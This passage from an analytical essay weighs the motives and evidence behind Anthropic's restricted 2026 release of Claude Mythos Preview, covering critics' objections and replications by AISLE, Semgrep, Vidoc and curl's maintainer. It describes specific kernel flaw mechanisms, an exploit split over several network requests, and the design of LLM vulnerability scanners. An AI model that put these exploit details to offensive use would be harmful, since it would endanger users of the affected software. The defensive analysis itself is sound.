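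Security firms had the most obvious commercial interest. CrowdStrike's chief executive, George Kurtz, told Salmon that AI was creating the "largest security demand driver" since businesses moved to the cloud. CrowdStrike's *Anthropic Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) combined its endorsement with a pitch for the company's Falcon security platform. The company said, without giving test results, that its assessment had confirmed that models like this work better with threat data and monitoring, both of which it sells.

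Investors saw the benefit at once. Anthropic's product launches had often pushed security companies' shares down, but this time CrowdStrike had its best day in over six months, according to Stocktwits' *CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Stocks Surge*. The next day, Ananthu C U (2026) reported in *Why JPMorgan sees further upside in Palo Alto and CrowdStrike stocks* that the bank's analysts had repeated their advice to favour the two companies' shares. JPMorgan and both companies it recommended were launch partners.

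On 23 April CrowdStrike (2026) launched Project QuiltWorks, a coalition with OpenAI and several consulting firms to help businesses fix the flaws that AI models were finding. By August, SiliconANGLE's *CrowdStrike’s post-Mythos surge* (2026) had attributed a record increase in CrowdStrike's recurring revenue to the urgency around Mythos.

CrowdStrike would have profited from public alarm whether or not Anthropic had exaggerated, so its endorsement is weak evidence that the warning was accurate. The endorsement could still be right, since a real increase in attacks would also raise demand for CrowdStrike's products. Mozilla's support is better evidence because Mozilla published something that others could check.

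### How much revenue Anthropic gave up

Wiblin argued that another reason to believe Anthropic was that withholding the model cost it money. Anthropic's annual run rate, its recent revenue scaled up to a full year, had grown from $9 billion at the end of December to $30 billion in early April. He took this growth as a sign of how much more useful the previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, had become. Since Mythos Preview had improved about twice as much as past trends predicted, he thought releasing it would probably push the run rate into the "hundreds of billions".

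*Against credulous AI hype*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objected that Wiblin did not explain where this figure came from and that it read like marketing for investors. The forum is part of a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good, and 80,000 Hours grew out of the same movement. The post suggested that Anthropic might instead be building excitement about a model that was not ready, before selling shares to the public. It also argued that revenue is a poor measure of economic value when AI companies heavily subsidise use of their models.

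The objection to the figure is sound. To reach even $200 billion, the run rate would have had to grow nearly sevenfold, which would have taken almost five months at the previous quarter's pace. Wiblin thought that pace might be a record for a company of that size. Anthropic would also have needed enough computing power to serve the new customers.

A more modest assumption is that releasing the model would have immediately doubled the run rate to $60 billion. Each month of delay would then have cost Anthropic $2.5 billion in revenue, before subtracting the expense of running the model. The total would depend on how long the delay lasted and how many customers bought Anthropic's other models in the meantime.

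The delay lasted only about two months, until the release of Claude Fable 5 in June (Willison, 2026). With the invented numbers above, that would have cost $5 billion. Marcus, in *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, mocked the reversal, saying that Anthropic had "tacked some guardrails on" and started selling a model it had called too dangerous. He also pointed out that Anthropic's valuation had leapt after the warning. If the warning helped cause that rise, Anthropic may have recovered some or all of what it lost in sales.

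A commenter replying to the forum post doubted that the warning was a sales tactic. Companies don't usually market a product to businesses by calling it extremely dangerous, or publish mistakes that outsiders would have struggled to find. Anthropic had admitted, for example, that a technical error in training exposed some of the model's private reasoning to the system that graded its work. This is a good reason to doubt that the documents were pure advertising.

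## The critics' case and the replies to it

Anthropic's critics raised different objections. Yann LeCun, Heidy Khlaaf and Gary Marcus mainly disputed what the company said about the model. Sam Altman and some financial commentators questioned its reasons for saying it. Altman also objected to the power such warnings can give a company, as David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, had the year before. Evidence that settles one of these disputes may not settle the others.

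| Objection | Who made it | What it concerns | Evidence that would help settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fear sells the product | Altman | Motive | Choices that cost Anthropic money and won it no publicity |
| Anthropic lacked the computing power for a full release | Sources of the Financial Times | Motive | Internal records from before the announcement |
| The warning helped a coming share sale | Financial commentators | Motive | What Anthropic told investors in private |
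| Anthropic fooled itself | LeCun | Facts | Tests by people with no stake in the model |
| Anthropic did not back up its claims | Khlaaf | Facts | Results that outsiders can check |
| The advance was smaller than it sounded | Marcus | Facts | Comparisons with other models on realistic targets |
| Fear justifies control by a few | Altman | Power | Who chooses the users, and who can overrule that choice |
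| Fear helps Anthropic shape regulation | Sacks | Power | Which rules Anthropic asks for, and whom they would burden |

Anthropic said little directly to its critics in spring 2026. It did not respond when Scientific American asked for comment, and its co-founder Jack Clark defended the project at a conference on 13 April without naming any critic. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave the most direct answers in a Bloomberg interview. A photo caption in Egypt Independent dates the interview to 30 April, but Bloomberg did not publish the extended version, *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026), until 17 June.

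### Fear as marketing

On the Core Memory podcast, Altman accused Anthropic of "fear-based marketing", though he admitted that some safety concerns are legitimate. TechCrunch's report, *Sam Altman throws shade at Anthropic’s cyber model, Mythos*, summed up his complaint as Anthropic using fear to make its product sound more impressive than it was.

Fear can sell security products. A head of security is more likely to lose the job for ignoring a warning that proves true than for paying for unnecessary protection. The people who issue warnings face similar incentives. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that organisations rarely "suffer commercial detriment by predicting calamity". Anthropic was also selling to the people it alarmed. Partners who used up their free credits would pay five times as much for Mythos Preview as the public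 later paid for Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic released in late May.

Altman had his own reasons to play down a rival's model, though that doesn't make him wrong. Soon after the announcement, OpenAI told some investors that it was adding computing capacity faster than Anthropic, according to a Bloomberg report quoted in Stratechery's *Mythos, Muse, and the Opportunity Cost of Compute*. OpenAI was also reportedly planning to restrict a similar model of its own. A reader commenting on one of Marcus's posts recalled 2024 rumours that OpenAI's o1 was too dangerous to release.

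When Bloomberg asked about people who thought the warning was just good marketing, Amodei replied that "we have suffered enormously commercially from not releasing this model". Cockatoo, a transcription service, has published the exchange. His claim is a better answer than an assurance of good faith, because Anthropic's accounts could in principle confirm or refute it. But he did not say how much the company had lost.

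Amodei went on to say that the model had "incredibly accelerated research within Anthropic" and would do the same for others if released. This weakens his case, because if the model speeds up research, withholding it extends Anthropic's lead over its rivals, which partly makes up for the lost sales. The remark is also hard to reconcile with the system card, in which Anthropic judged that the model could not automate or greatly speed up AI research. Amodei may have been speaking loosely, while the system card applied a defined threshold, but readers who relied on the card would not have expected so strong a claim.

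In the same interview, Amodei said that Anthropic could be more cautious now that it was the commercial leader, and that a company further behind would have found this very hard. That makes the decision easier to believe, since Anthropic did not have to risk its survival, but it also makes the sacrifice look smaller.

In *Claude Mythos #3*, Zvi Mowshowitz offered a broader defence, arguing that AI companies are more likely to play down their fears than to exaggerate them. He accepted that they have played up risks in specific situations. His argument depends on what company leaders privately believe, which outsiders can rarely check.

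By August, Amodei wanted critics to drop "all this stuff about messaging and marketing". In a passage that Willison quoted, he wrote that the most accurate criticism of AI companies, including his own, was that they had not yet delivered the great benefits they had promised, and he thought critics should say that instead.

### The shortage of computing power

A more mundane explanation is that Anthropic lacked the computers to offer the model to everyone. The Financial Times, citing "multiple people with knowledge of the matter", reported that Anthropic was holding the model back until it had the capacity to serve customers. The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* relayed the report and said there might be some truth to it. Because the sources were anonymous, readers could not tell whether they worked for Anthropic, a supplier or an investor.

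The best evidence for this explanation is a draft blog post that Anthropic wrote before the argument began and accidentally exposed in March. In it, the company described Mythos as "a large, compute-intensive model" that was very expensive to run. According to The Information, Anthropic also wrote that it would have to make the model "much more efficient before any general release". The Information added that Claude had become less reliable because Anthropic's servers could not keep up with demand.

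Amodei told Bloomberg that Anthropic had planned for its computing needs to grow tenfold in a year. Revenue more than tripled in the first quarter of 2026, a rate that would multiply it by about 80 over a year. Tenfold annual growth is about 1.78 times per quarter, so if computing needs rose in line with revenue, demand at the end of March was nearly 70% above plan. Amodei denied that Anthropic had bought too little "by any reasonable standard", and said more capacity "might just take a month or two" to obtain. Parekh reports in *AI*, a newsletter post about the shortage, that Anthropic agreed in May to use all the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 1 data centre in Memphis.

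Stratechery argued that offering Mythos widely would have forced Anthropic to turn away other business, because a computer serving one customer cannot serve another. Flat-fee subscribers would have made this worse, because they can use a great deal of computing without paying more. On this argument, it made business sense to offer the model only to a few companies that could pay for what they used.

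Stratechery also thought limited access would help Anthropic keep its prices up by making the model harder to distil. Anthropic had accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude and train their own models on the answers. Anthropic had both commercial and safety reasons to prevent this, since a distilled open-weight model could undercut its prices and give anyone Mythos's hacking skills. Despite its suspicions, Stratechery supported using Mythos to find and fix flaws, arguing that if this model was not a major threat, a later one would be.

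Lee (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s Capacity Pinch Cracks the Door for OpenAI* on 7 May that Anthropic answered the capacity theory by saying it had restricted the model purely for safety. The leaked draft makes "purely" hard to accept, but a shortage of computers does not show that the worry about safety was false. In April, Anthropic may have lacked both the computers and the safeguards it needed to release the model.

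The terms of access help somewhat to distinguish the two explanations. A company that was merely short of computing power would have sold access to the highest bidders and let them use the model for whatever they valued most. Anthropic restricted its partners to cybersecurity work, included a non-profit and promised up to $100 million of free use. A shortage explains the small launch far better than it explains these choices. A sceptic could answer that cybersecurity made the best advertisement, and that Microsoft and JPMorganChase were customers Anthropic wanted anyway.

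The public release in June fits both accounts. Anthropic had added safeguards to Claude Fable 5, which is consistent with the safety explanation. It had also signed deals for more computing power, and it charged 60% less for Fable 5 than for Mythos Preview, which suggests that the new model was cheaper to run. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5*, subscribers could use the model at no extra cost until 22 June, after which they needed to buy credits. A company still worried about capacity might well set such a limit.

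If computing power was scarce, as the Financial Times reported, Anthropic also gave up less money than Amodei implied, which weakens his best reply to Altman. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a chip earns $10 an hour running an older model and would earn $12 an hour running Mythos Preview. Withholding the new model would then cost Anthropic $12 an hour for each chip left idle, but only $2 an hour for each chip kept busy with the older model.

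### The coming share sale

Anthropic, then valued at around $380 billion, was also preparing to go public. On 10 April, Nolan (2026) noted in *What Anthropic’s too-dangerous-to-release AI model means for its upcoming IPO* that withholding a product was unusual for a company in that position but might pay off in the long run. Investors pay for the profits they expect later, and a model too powerful to sell suggests that its maker is well ahead of its competitors.

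By the time Amodei gave his interview, Bloomberg had reported valuations of nearly a trillion dollars for Anthropic. But a company whose revenue has more than tripled in three months does not need a frightening announcement to attract investors, and nobody has shown how much the warning added to those valuations.

The Next Web called the timing of the June release "carefully calibrated for maximum commercial impact", because Anthropic had just confidentially filed the prospectus for its share sale. If so, the sale may help explain why Anthropic ended the restriction when it did, but it explains less well why the restriction began, since a company about to go public normally wants to report as much revenue as possible. Exaggerating the case for the restriction would also have been risky, because shareholders can sue over misleading statements.

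The prospectus was public by late October. Fortune reported that it listed the end of humanity among the risks to the business, along with the feud with the Pentagon. Anthropic thus repeated its gravest warning to the investors it was, on this theory, trying to impress. This does not prove the warning was sincere, because companies list risks partly to protect themselves from lawsuits. Anthropic does not seem to have answered the share-sale theory beyond its general denial that the warning was marketing.

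### What a motive can prove

Even if Altman was right that Anthropic wanted publicity, the model could still be dangerous. A motive to exaggerate only affects how much people should trust the warning, and simple arithmetic shows the size of that effect.

An outsider might think a new model is as likely to be dangerous as not. If a company with no reason to exaggerate warns about 90% of its dangerous models and, by mistake, 10% of its safe ones, its warning should make the outsider 90% sure that the model is dangerous. If a company that profits from alarm warns about 90% of its dangerous models and 60% of its safe ones, its warning should make the outsider 60% sure, because 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.6) = 0.6. If a company issued the same warning about every model, the outsider would learn nothing from it and stay at 50%.

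However strong Anthropic's motive to exaggerate, its warning should not lower a listener's estimate of the danger below where it started. A listener who suspects Anthropic's motives therefore has good reason to discount the warning and look for other evidence, but not to conclude that the model is harmless. Stratechery compared Anthropic's way of announcing models to the boy who cried wolf, and added that in the fable the wolf does come in the end.

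Even if testers prove that Mythos Preview is dangerous, that does not show that Anthropic withheld it for safety's sake, because a company seeking publicity would also welcome a true claim of danger. Mozilla's fixes and AISI's trial are evidence about the model but very weak evidence about Anthropic's intentions.

Decisions in which safety and profit conflict are better evidence of intentions. Amodei offered two from before Mythos. Anthropic delayed the first release of Claude by a few months, and it later cut off access to its models in China. He said the cutoff cost several hundred million dollars at a time when that was a significant share of revenue. These decisions make it more believable that Anthropic would give up sales for a principle. But the figure is Amodei's own, and the cutoff also hurt Chinese competitors.

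### The charge of self-deception

LeCun's accusation is hard to reconcile with Altman's. In the post that NewsX reproduced, LeCun called the reaction to Mythos "BS from self-delusion". People who delude themselves believe what they say, so if LeCun was right, Anthropic made an honest mistake and was not cynically frightening its customers.

Anthropic's researchers could easily have overestimated the model. They helped build it, chose what to test it on and used another copy of it to filter the results. People who have spent months on a project may remember its successes better than its failures. Unless they give an older model the same task, they may also credit the new one with something the older one could have done.

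LeCun called the whole affair self-delusion in reply to AISLE, whose experiment suggested that small, cheap models could do much of the same analysis when given the relevant pieces of code. According to The Decoder, AISLE and Vidoc Security, which ran a similar test, disputed how far ahead of other models Mythos Preview was, but not how well it performed overall. LeCun's claim therefore went beyond the results he was responding to.

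The best answer to LeCun is AISI's trial, because wishful thinking at Anthropic cannot explain an improvement that someone else measured. Wishful thinking could still have affected what Anthropic inferred about the danger to well-defended organisations, which the trial did not cover. Nobody at Anthropic appears to have answered LeCun by name.

### The missing evidence

Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, argued that Anthropic had not substantiated its claims. This objection is more careful than LeCun's because it does not depend on showing that any claim was false. Anthropic had made the claims and controlled access to the model, so it was responsible for providing evidence that others could examine.

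A friend of Marcus who works in cybersecurity had similar doubts. In a text message that Marcus published, the friend did not question all of the results, but wanted to know under what conditions Anthropic had found the flaws and what role people had played. If experts picked the most promising code, threw out hundreds of bad reports and rewrote the exploits that nearly worked, the model contributed much less than if it did all this itself.

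Anthropic does not appear to have answered Khlaaf directly. At the launch, it had already said it was keeping most of the flaws secret because of coordinated disclosure.

A company can keep a flaw secret and still publish how many reports its checkers examined, how many they rejected and how many hours they spent. Those totals would not tell an attacker where to look. The company can also run an older model on the same code and report the difference. Khlaaf's objection is strongest where Anthropic could have safely published such figures and did not.

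Khlaaf's objection was also about the evidence available in early April, so later evidence could answer it without showing that Khlaaf had been wrong to raise it. Mozilla's published fixes partly answered it for one browser, but not for the other browsers and operating systems.

### Marcus's three reasons

Marcus was harsher in his second post on the subject than in his first. In Marcus's *Three reasons to think that the Claude Mythos announcement from Anthropic was overblown*, he wrote that "to a certain degree, I feel that we were played". He gave these reasons:

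1. Anthropic had tested the model on an easier task than a real attacker would face, with the protection known as sandboxing switched off.
2. Open-weight models could already do a fair amount of what Mythos Preview could do, at least in simplified conditions.
3. The model was better than other recent models, but only by the sort of step one would expect.

If all three are right, the public had less to fear in April than the headlines suggested, though there may still have been some danger. Marcus did not deny that. He called the demonstration a proof of concept that showed the need "to get our regulatory and technical house in order". He objected partly to the press coverage, including a newspaper column in which Thomas Friedman worried about children accidentally blowing up the power grid.

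Clark's remarks on 13 April come closest to a reply from Anthropic, although he was not responding to Marcus. "This is not a special model," he said, according to Washington Technology's *World needs to ‘get ready’ for more powerful AI, Anthropic co-founder says* (2026). He expected other companies to have similar systems within a few months, and Chinese open-weight models to follow "a year to a year and a half later". Semafor's *Anthropic co-founder* (2026), an account of the same talk, reports that he expected the Chinese models within a year and a half in total. The longer timeline would give defenders until the second half of 2027, or even early 2028, before anyone could download such a model.

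Clark came close to accepting Marcus's third reason when he said that earlier models had already led Anthropic to expect these abilities to emerge in the next very large model it trained. He saw that as a reason for people to prepare. Someone trying to sell the model would be unlikely to describe its abilities as expected. In the Bloomberg programme, however, Anthropic's side described the improvement in finding flaws as "a particularly large jump", which fits less well with Marcus's view.

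A modest improvement can also have large effects when a task has many steps. If an attack takes ten steps and fails when any one of them goes wrong, a model that gets each step right 70% of the time will complete about 3% of its attacks (0.7^10 ≈ 0.028). At 90% per step, it will complete about 35%, or twelve times as many. Marcus and Anthropic could therefore both be describing the same model accurately, if he is looking at progress on individual steps and the company is counting successful break-ins.

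Martin took a position between theirs. He told Scientific American that Mythos Preview was "a big deal" but "unlikely to prove to be the end of the world".

### Control by a few

Altman's other complaint was that people who want to keep AI in few hands can use fear to justify it. Anthropic cannot answer this with better evidence about the model, because if its claims were entirely true, it would matter even more who had the model and who had chosen them.

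Bloomberg asked why anyone should be comfortable with Anthropic having that power. A speaker for Anthropic replied that the company had a specific fear about cybersecurity and chose the users with that in mind, and had not set out to decide "who gets the power". The speaker acknowledged that deciding where to draw the line was complicated and that Anthropic might not do it perfectly.

This reasonably explains how Anthropic chose its partners, but Altman's complaint was about who gets to choose. The programme also included a claim that some of the first companies to try the model had called it "a super weapon" and begged Anthropic not to release it. Anthropic's side did not name them. Those companies already had the model, so they would have lost an advantage over their competitors in a general release.

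Amodei and Marcus disagreed about the announcement, but both thought a company should not be the only judge of its own model. Amodei accepted much of the critics' underlying worry. He said he was scared of both companies and governments having this technology, and he called for a legal requirement to test models before release. Marcus also wanted government oversight, along with an international agency and a treaty.

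Sacks would have seen that proposal as part of the problem. On 14 October 2025, almost six months before the announcement, he wrote that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture means bending regulation to suit a company it is supposed to control. Pietsch (2025) reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* that Sacks was responding to a post by Clark and blamed Anthropic for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting start-ups. Unlike Altman, Sacks conceded nothing to Anthropic in the lines Pietsch quoted.

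Amodei replied to this criticism without naming Sacks. He complained that people who had said even transparency rules would destroy innovation were now, at the first real danger, talking about the government seizing AI companies. He said Anthropic had always wanted something more moderate. This answers the charge of inconsistency better than the charge of self-interest, because a company can profit from a view it has held for years.

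Sacks's charge does not fit the April decision well, since Anthropic imposed no rule on anyone else by withholding its own model. It is a more serious objection to the compulsory testing that Amodei asked for. If a test costs every developer the same, it will burden a start-up much more than it burdens Anthropic, unless lawmakers exempt small companies or pay for the test. But a law requiring tests could also allow a regulator to overrule Anthropic.

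## Whether cheap public models could already do the same

Marcus's second reason for calling the announcement overblown was that open-weight models could already do a fair amount of what Mythos Preview did. If so, withholding Mythos Preview achieved little. The main evidence in April came from AISLE, the security company LeCun had been responding to.

### AISLE's experiment

Stanislav Fort, AISLE's founder and chief scientist, described the experiment in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* within two days of Anthropic's announcement. He extracted the functions (named blocks of code that each do one job) containing two of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. He gave these to eight small, cheap models, most of them open-weight. Each model answered a single request without tools, so it could not run the code or look at the rest of the program.

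The FreeBSD function sets aside 128 bytes of memory and fills 32 of them with a header. It then copies up to 400 bytes from whoever is connecting into the remaining 96, so as many as 304 bytes can spill into neighbouring memory. All eight models detected this overflow. The smallest, GPT-OSS-20b, uses 3.6 billion parameters at a time and costs $0.11 per million tokens.

The OpenBSD flaw was much harder for the models, because it depends on a subtraction that goes wrong when two numbers are very far apart. GPT-OSS-120b, an open-weight model that uses 5.1 billion parameters at a time, recovered the full reasoning and proposed essentially the same fix as OpenBSD's maintainers. Kimi K2, another open-weight model, got part of the way, and the rest failed. Qwen3 32B, which had rated the FreeBSD flaw critical, called the OpenBSD code "robust to such scenarios".

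Fort also gave the models hints. He told them that the length of the FreeBSD data came from a network packet, which implies that an attacker controls it. For OpenBSD, he suggested that they consider "wraparound behavior", which is central to the flaw.

Fort calls this uneven pattern a "jagged frontier", and he saw it again when he tested models on a short piece of code that looks vulnerable but is safe. GPT-OSS-20b correctly judged the code safe, while many larger and more expensive models flagged it as vulnerable. But he first ran that test in May 2025, and Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's best generally available model in early April 2026, now passes it.

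He also asked the models how an attacker might exploit the FreeBSD flaw, after telling them which of the system's usual protections were missing. All seven models in this part of the test chose a suitable technique. They then had to fit an attack of more than 1,000 bytes into about 300 bytes. Mythos Preview had solved this by spreading the attack over several network requests (six according to Carlini and colleagues, 15 according to Fort). None of the cheap models proposed this. Some suggested shorter attacks or other ways round the limit, but Fort did not test whether these would work.

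AISLE had a commercial interest in the result. It sells an AI system for finding and repairing flaws, and Fort concluded that the advantage in this business lies in "the system, not the model". But he also wrote that Mythos Preview was almost certainly capable "to an outstanding degree", and that he was disputing only how exclusive its abilities were. Because the models he tested were given the right function, he regarded their scores as an upper bound on what they would achieve if they had to search for flaws on their own.

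### Repaired code and false alarms

A reader, Chase Brower, then gave GPT-OSS-20b the repaired version of the FreeBSD function, and the model still reported a vulnerability. Fort called this a fair test and ran six models on both versions, three times each. They flagged the flawed code in all 18 runs, but they also flagged the repaired code in 12 of 18. The most common explanation in their output was that an attacker could get past the new check with a negative length, which is impossible because the program stores the length as a number that cannot be negative.

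The table shows these results alongside Fort's grades for the OpenBSD flaw. It also includes one run of Gemma 4 31B that is not part of the 18.

| Model | Runs that correctly cleared the repaired FreeBSD code | Grade on the OpenBSD flaw |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120b | 3 of 3 | A+ |
| Kimi K2 | 0 of 3 | A- |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0 of 1 | B+ |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0 of 3 | B- |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | Not tested | C+ |
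| GPT-OSS-20b | 0 of 3 | C |
| Codestral 2508 | 1 of 3 | D |
| Qwen3 32B | 2 of 3 | F |

A detector that called every function vulnerable would also have scored 18 out of 18 on the flawed code. In real software nearly all functions are sound, so even a moderate false-alarm rate produces many more false alarms than real findings. Suppose a program has 10,000 functions and 10 are flawed. A detector with the overall rates in Fort's test would flag all 10 and two-thirds of the other 9,990, or 6,660 sound functions. Checking all 6,670 alarms at 15 minutes each would take one person about 42 working weeks.

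This extrapolates from a tiny sample. All 18 runs on repaired code used the same function, which differs from the flawed version by one added check, so it was probably harder to recognize as safe than ordinary safe code. Fort also thinks his prompt nudged the models towards reporting something. Results behind the average varied widely between models, although three runs are weak evidence about any one of them. A model that wrongly flags safe code half the time would still have a one-in-eight chance of getting all three runs right.

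The false-alarm rate would still have to be very low for the list to be manageable. At 1%, the detector would raise about 110 alarms, of which 10 would be real. Fort saw the result as support for his argument, because a good system around the model would filter out the errors.

### Finding a flaw and recognising one

The usual reply to AISLE was that recognising a flaw in a few dozen lines of code is a different task from finding it in a whole operating system. Mythos Preview had searched whole programs without being told which function to look at or what kind of mistake to expect.

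Salvatore Sanfilippo, who created the database software Redis and posts as antirez, called Fort's approach "completely broken methodology, with a big conflict of interest". He argued that giving small models pieces of a program does not reproduce what a large model can do with the whole program. Weaker models had failed when he tried them on Redis. But he had just found many bugs in Redis with a few simple scripts and a frontier model, and he told readers they could have such models for $20. His objection counts against AISLE's claim about small models, but not against the claim that the public already had models that were good at finding flaws.

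Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) tested the reply by giving five public models the whole file containing each flaw and asking them to find the vulnerability, eight times per model. Semgrep also sells code-scanning tools. None of the models gave a fully correct account of either flaw. On OpenBSD, Opus 4.6 identified the wrong function every time. On FreeBSD, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 came closest, naming the right function and part of the mechanism in two of eight runs.

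The models did much better when Semgrep gave them only the function. Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro then recognised the FreeBSD flaw in every run. On OpenBSD, Opus 4.6 explained the flaw fully once and partly seven times, while Gemini failed all eight times. The experiment is good evidence that searching is a large part of the difficulty, even within a single file.

Semgrep's test is weaker evidence that Mythos Preview was far ahead, because Semgrep could not run that model on the same task. Eight attempts are also few compared with the thousand or so runs Anthropic made across OpenBSD. A model that succeeds one time in ten will fail all eight attempts about 43% of the time (0.9^8 ≈ 0.43), and an attacker can keep trying.

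A second replication was more successful with the same public models. Vidoc Security's *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models* describes running Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 in a free coding tool. Vidoc chose the file, and the model planned how to divide it into sections. Separate copies of the model each examined one section and could look elsewhere in the program to check their ideas.

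| Software with the flaw | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| FreeBSD | Found in 3 of 3 runs | Found in 3 of 3 runs |
| OpenBSD | Found in 3 of 3 runs | Found in 0 of 3 runs |
| Botan, a cryptography library | Found in 3 of 3 runs | Found in 3 of 3 runs |
| FFmpeg | Partial | Partial |
| wolfSSL, a cryptography library | Partial | Partial |

Opus 4.6 found the OpenBSD flaw in every Vidoc run, but in none of the Semgrep runs that gave it the whole file. The most likely explanation is that Vidoc's system divided the code into sections. It split the FreeBSD file into 42, so each copy of the model had little to read. This is good evidence for AISLE's claim that the surrounding system matters. It also answers part of the objection about hints, because the model chose the section boundaries itself.

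But a person still chose the file, knowing it contained a serious flaw. Vidoc Security put the cost at under $30 a file. At $30 each, checking the roughly 35,000 files in FreeBSD's kernel code would cost about $1 million, so an attacker who didn't know which files were flawed would also need a good way of choosing them. Vidoc did not try to reproduce Anthropic's full FreeBSD exploit, and it too was promoting a product that turns model output into usable findings.

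The Decoder concluded from the two replications that the gap between Mythos Preview and public models was much smaller than Anthropic implied, at least in finding flaws. That is a reasonable reading for large public models such as Opus 4.6, but AISLE had not yet shown that very small models could search for flaws.

### AISLE's answer

In *System Over Model*, Fort tried to show this later in April with a deliberately simple scanner that reads every file in a program. A cheap model first writes a briefing on each file, noting where outside data enters, and then uses the briefing to look for flaws. In further rounds it tries to reject each finding, and it can search the rest of the code for evidence.

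Fort tested the scanner with six models on the 1,653-line file that had contained the FreeBSD flaw. With three runs per model on each version of the file, it caught the flaw in 13 of 18 runs and wrongly reported it in the repaired version in 1 of 18. The models missed a few more real flaws than in his earlier test but raised far fewer false alarms.

He next ran the scanner on FreeBSD's whole kernel, about 7.5 million lines of code, and it produced hundreds of findings. Fort reviewed the 30 to 40 most promising with the help of AI coding assistants, and a number were real, previously unreported bugs. A FreeBSD maintainer had confirmed at least one by the time Fort published. Another was a memory error about 26 years old, whose severity FreeBSD's security team had yet to judge. These scans, a similar one of OpenBSD and all the tests cost less than $100.

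This shows that cheap models can search a large codebase and find something new, but not that they can find what Mythos Preview found. Fort does not report rediscovering the subtle OpenBSD flaw, and he expected the scanner to miss many of the more complex flaws that AISLE's full system had found in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library.

The low false-alarm count also covered only the one flaw he was looking for. clearbluejar, in *System Over Model, Tested*, ran the scanner on about 50 FreeBSD files with an open-weight model and checked all 30 findings by hand. Only one was a real defect, and it was not the flaw Mythos Preview had found. The model missed that flaw because it hallucinated a safety check.

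The miss was bad luck, since the same model caught the flaw in all 17 repeat scans of that file. The false alarms were harder to fix. The blogger, who also teaches courses on this kind of work, added a stage to check whether an attacker could reach each supposed flaw. That cut the list from 30 to five, which a person still had to review. The whole exercise cost about $12.

AISLE's commercial system has a stronger record than this simple scanner. In *AISLE matches Anthropic Mythos on FreeBSD zero-days*, Fort counted three AISLE discoveries among FreeBSD's eight security advisories for April. He also credited Anthropic with three, but only by including the showcased flaw, which FreeBSD had announced in March. The tally shows that a small company could find serious zero-days in a system Anthropic had searched closely. It is weak evidence of what a novice could do with a cheap model, because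 AISLE employs security researchers and had spent about a year building its system.

AISLE's message shifted over the summer. In April, Fort had called detection of the FreeBSD flaw "commoditized". In July his colleague Ondrej Vlcek argued in *The Economics of Security Vulnerabilities* that discovery was not becoming a commodity. Vlcek accepted that shallow flaws were now cheap to find, but pointed out that brokers pay up to $9 million for the best smartphone exploits, up from a maximum of $1.5 million in 2016. The two positions are compatible if easy flaws are cheap to find and hard ones remain scarce. Both also favour AISLE's business, since customers who believed a cheap model could find everything would not need its system.

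### One flaw in curl

Critics got a result from Mythos Preview itself in May, when Daniel Stenberg published *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026). Someone with access had run the model on curl, the file-transfer tool Stenberg leads. The Linux Foundation had offered him his own access, but it was delayed for weeks, and he agreed to receive a report instead.

The model examined about 178,000 lines of code and listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After several hours' work, curl's security team confirmed one and rated it low severity. Three were false positives describing behaviour that curl's documentation already explained, and the team classed the fifth as an ordinary bug. The report also described about twenty bugs that the model did not classify as vulnerabilities, with hardly any false alarms.

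Stenberg concluded that the hype had been "primarily marketing". He saw no evidence that Mythos Preview found more, or more advanced, problems than the AI tools curl had already used. He added that curl was one codebase and that the model might do better on others. He also thought AI tools were far better at finding flaws than older tools, and that "all modern AI models are good at this now".

The comparison put Mythos Preview at a disadvantage because other tools had already searched curl. Over the previous eight to ten months, tools from AISLE, OpenAI and Zeropath had led to between 200 and 300 fixes, including fixes for probably a dozen or more vulnerabilities. Stenberg acknowledged that these tools had found the easier bugs. The curl team had also spent decades hardening the code. A model much better than its predecessors could therefore still find little there.

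That explanation is not enough, because curl still had many flaws. Its next release, in June, fixed a record 18 vulnerabilities. AISLE says its system found six of them, including the oldest flaw ever reported in curl, so at least that one was in the code when Mythos Preview scanned it. However, a single scan is a limited test, and nobody has said how much computing went into the curl report.

The pattern recurred in August, when Stenberg posted that Mythos could find nothing more in curl. Fort (2026), in *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero*, reports that AISLE then sent curl 29 findings, of which the maintainers accepted six as low-severity vulnerabilities. This is better evidence than AISLE's own tests because the maintainers judged the findings themselves. But Anthropic had released Mythos 5 by then, and Stenberg did not specify which Mythos he meant.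 Fort also did not say which models AISLE had used or how much the search had cost.

The reports that strangers sent to curl may be better evidence than any of these contests. Stenberg (2026), in *curl up 2026 summary*, dates the surge in good AI-assisted reports to about March, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. By late May, curl was receiving more than one security report a day, twice the rate of 2025. The people who sent reports in March had only public models, or tools built on them, and they were finding real flaws in some of the most closely examined code in the world. Few of those flaws were dangerous, though, and the last curl flaw rated high severity dated from October 2023.

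Stenberg reports in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that 81 vulnerabilities had been confirmed that year by November. That month, a newer Anthropic scanning service sent him 45 more supposed vulnerabilities. The maintainers confirmed five, all low severity, and classed 36 as ordinary bugs.

### If finding flaws is common but exploiting them is not

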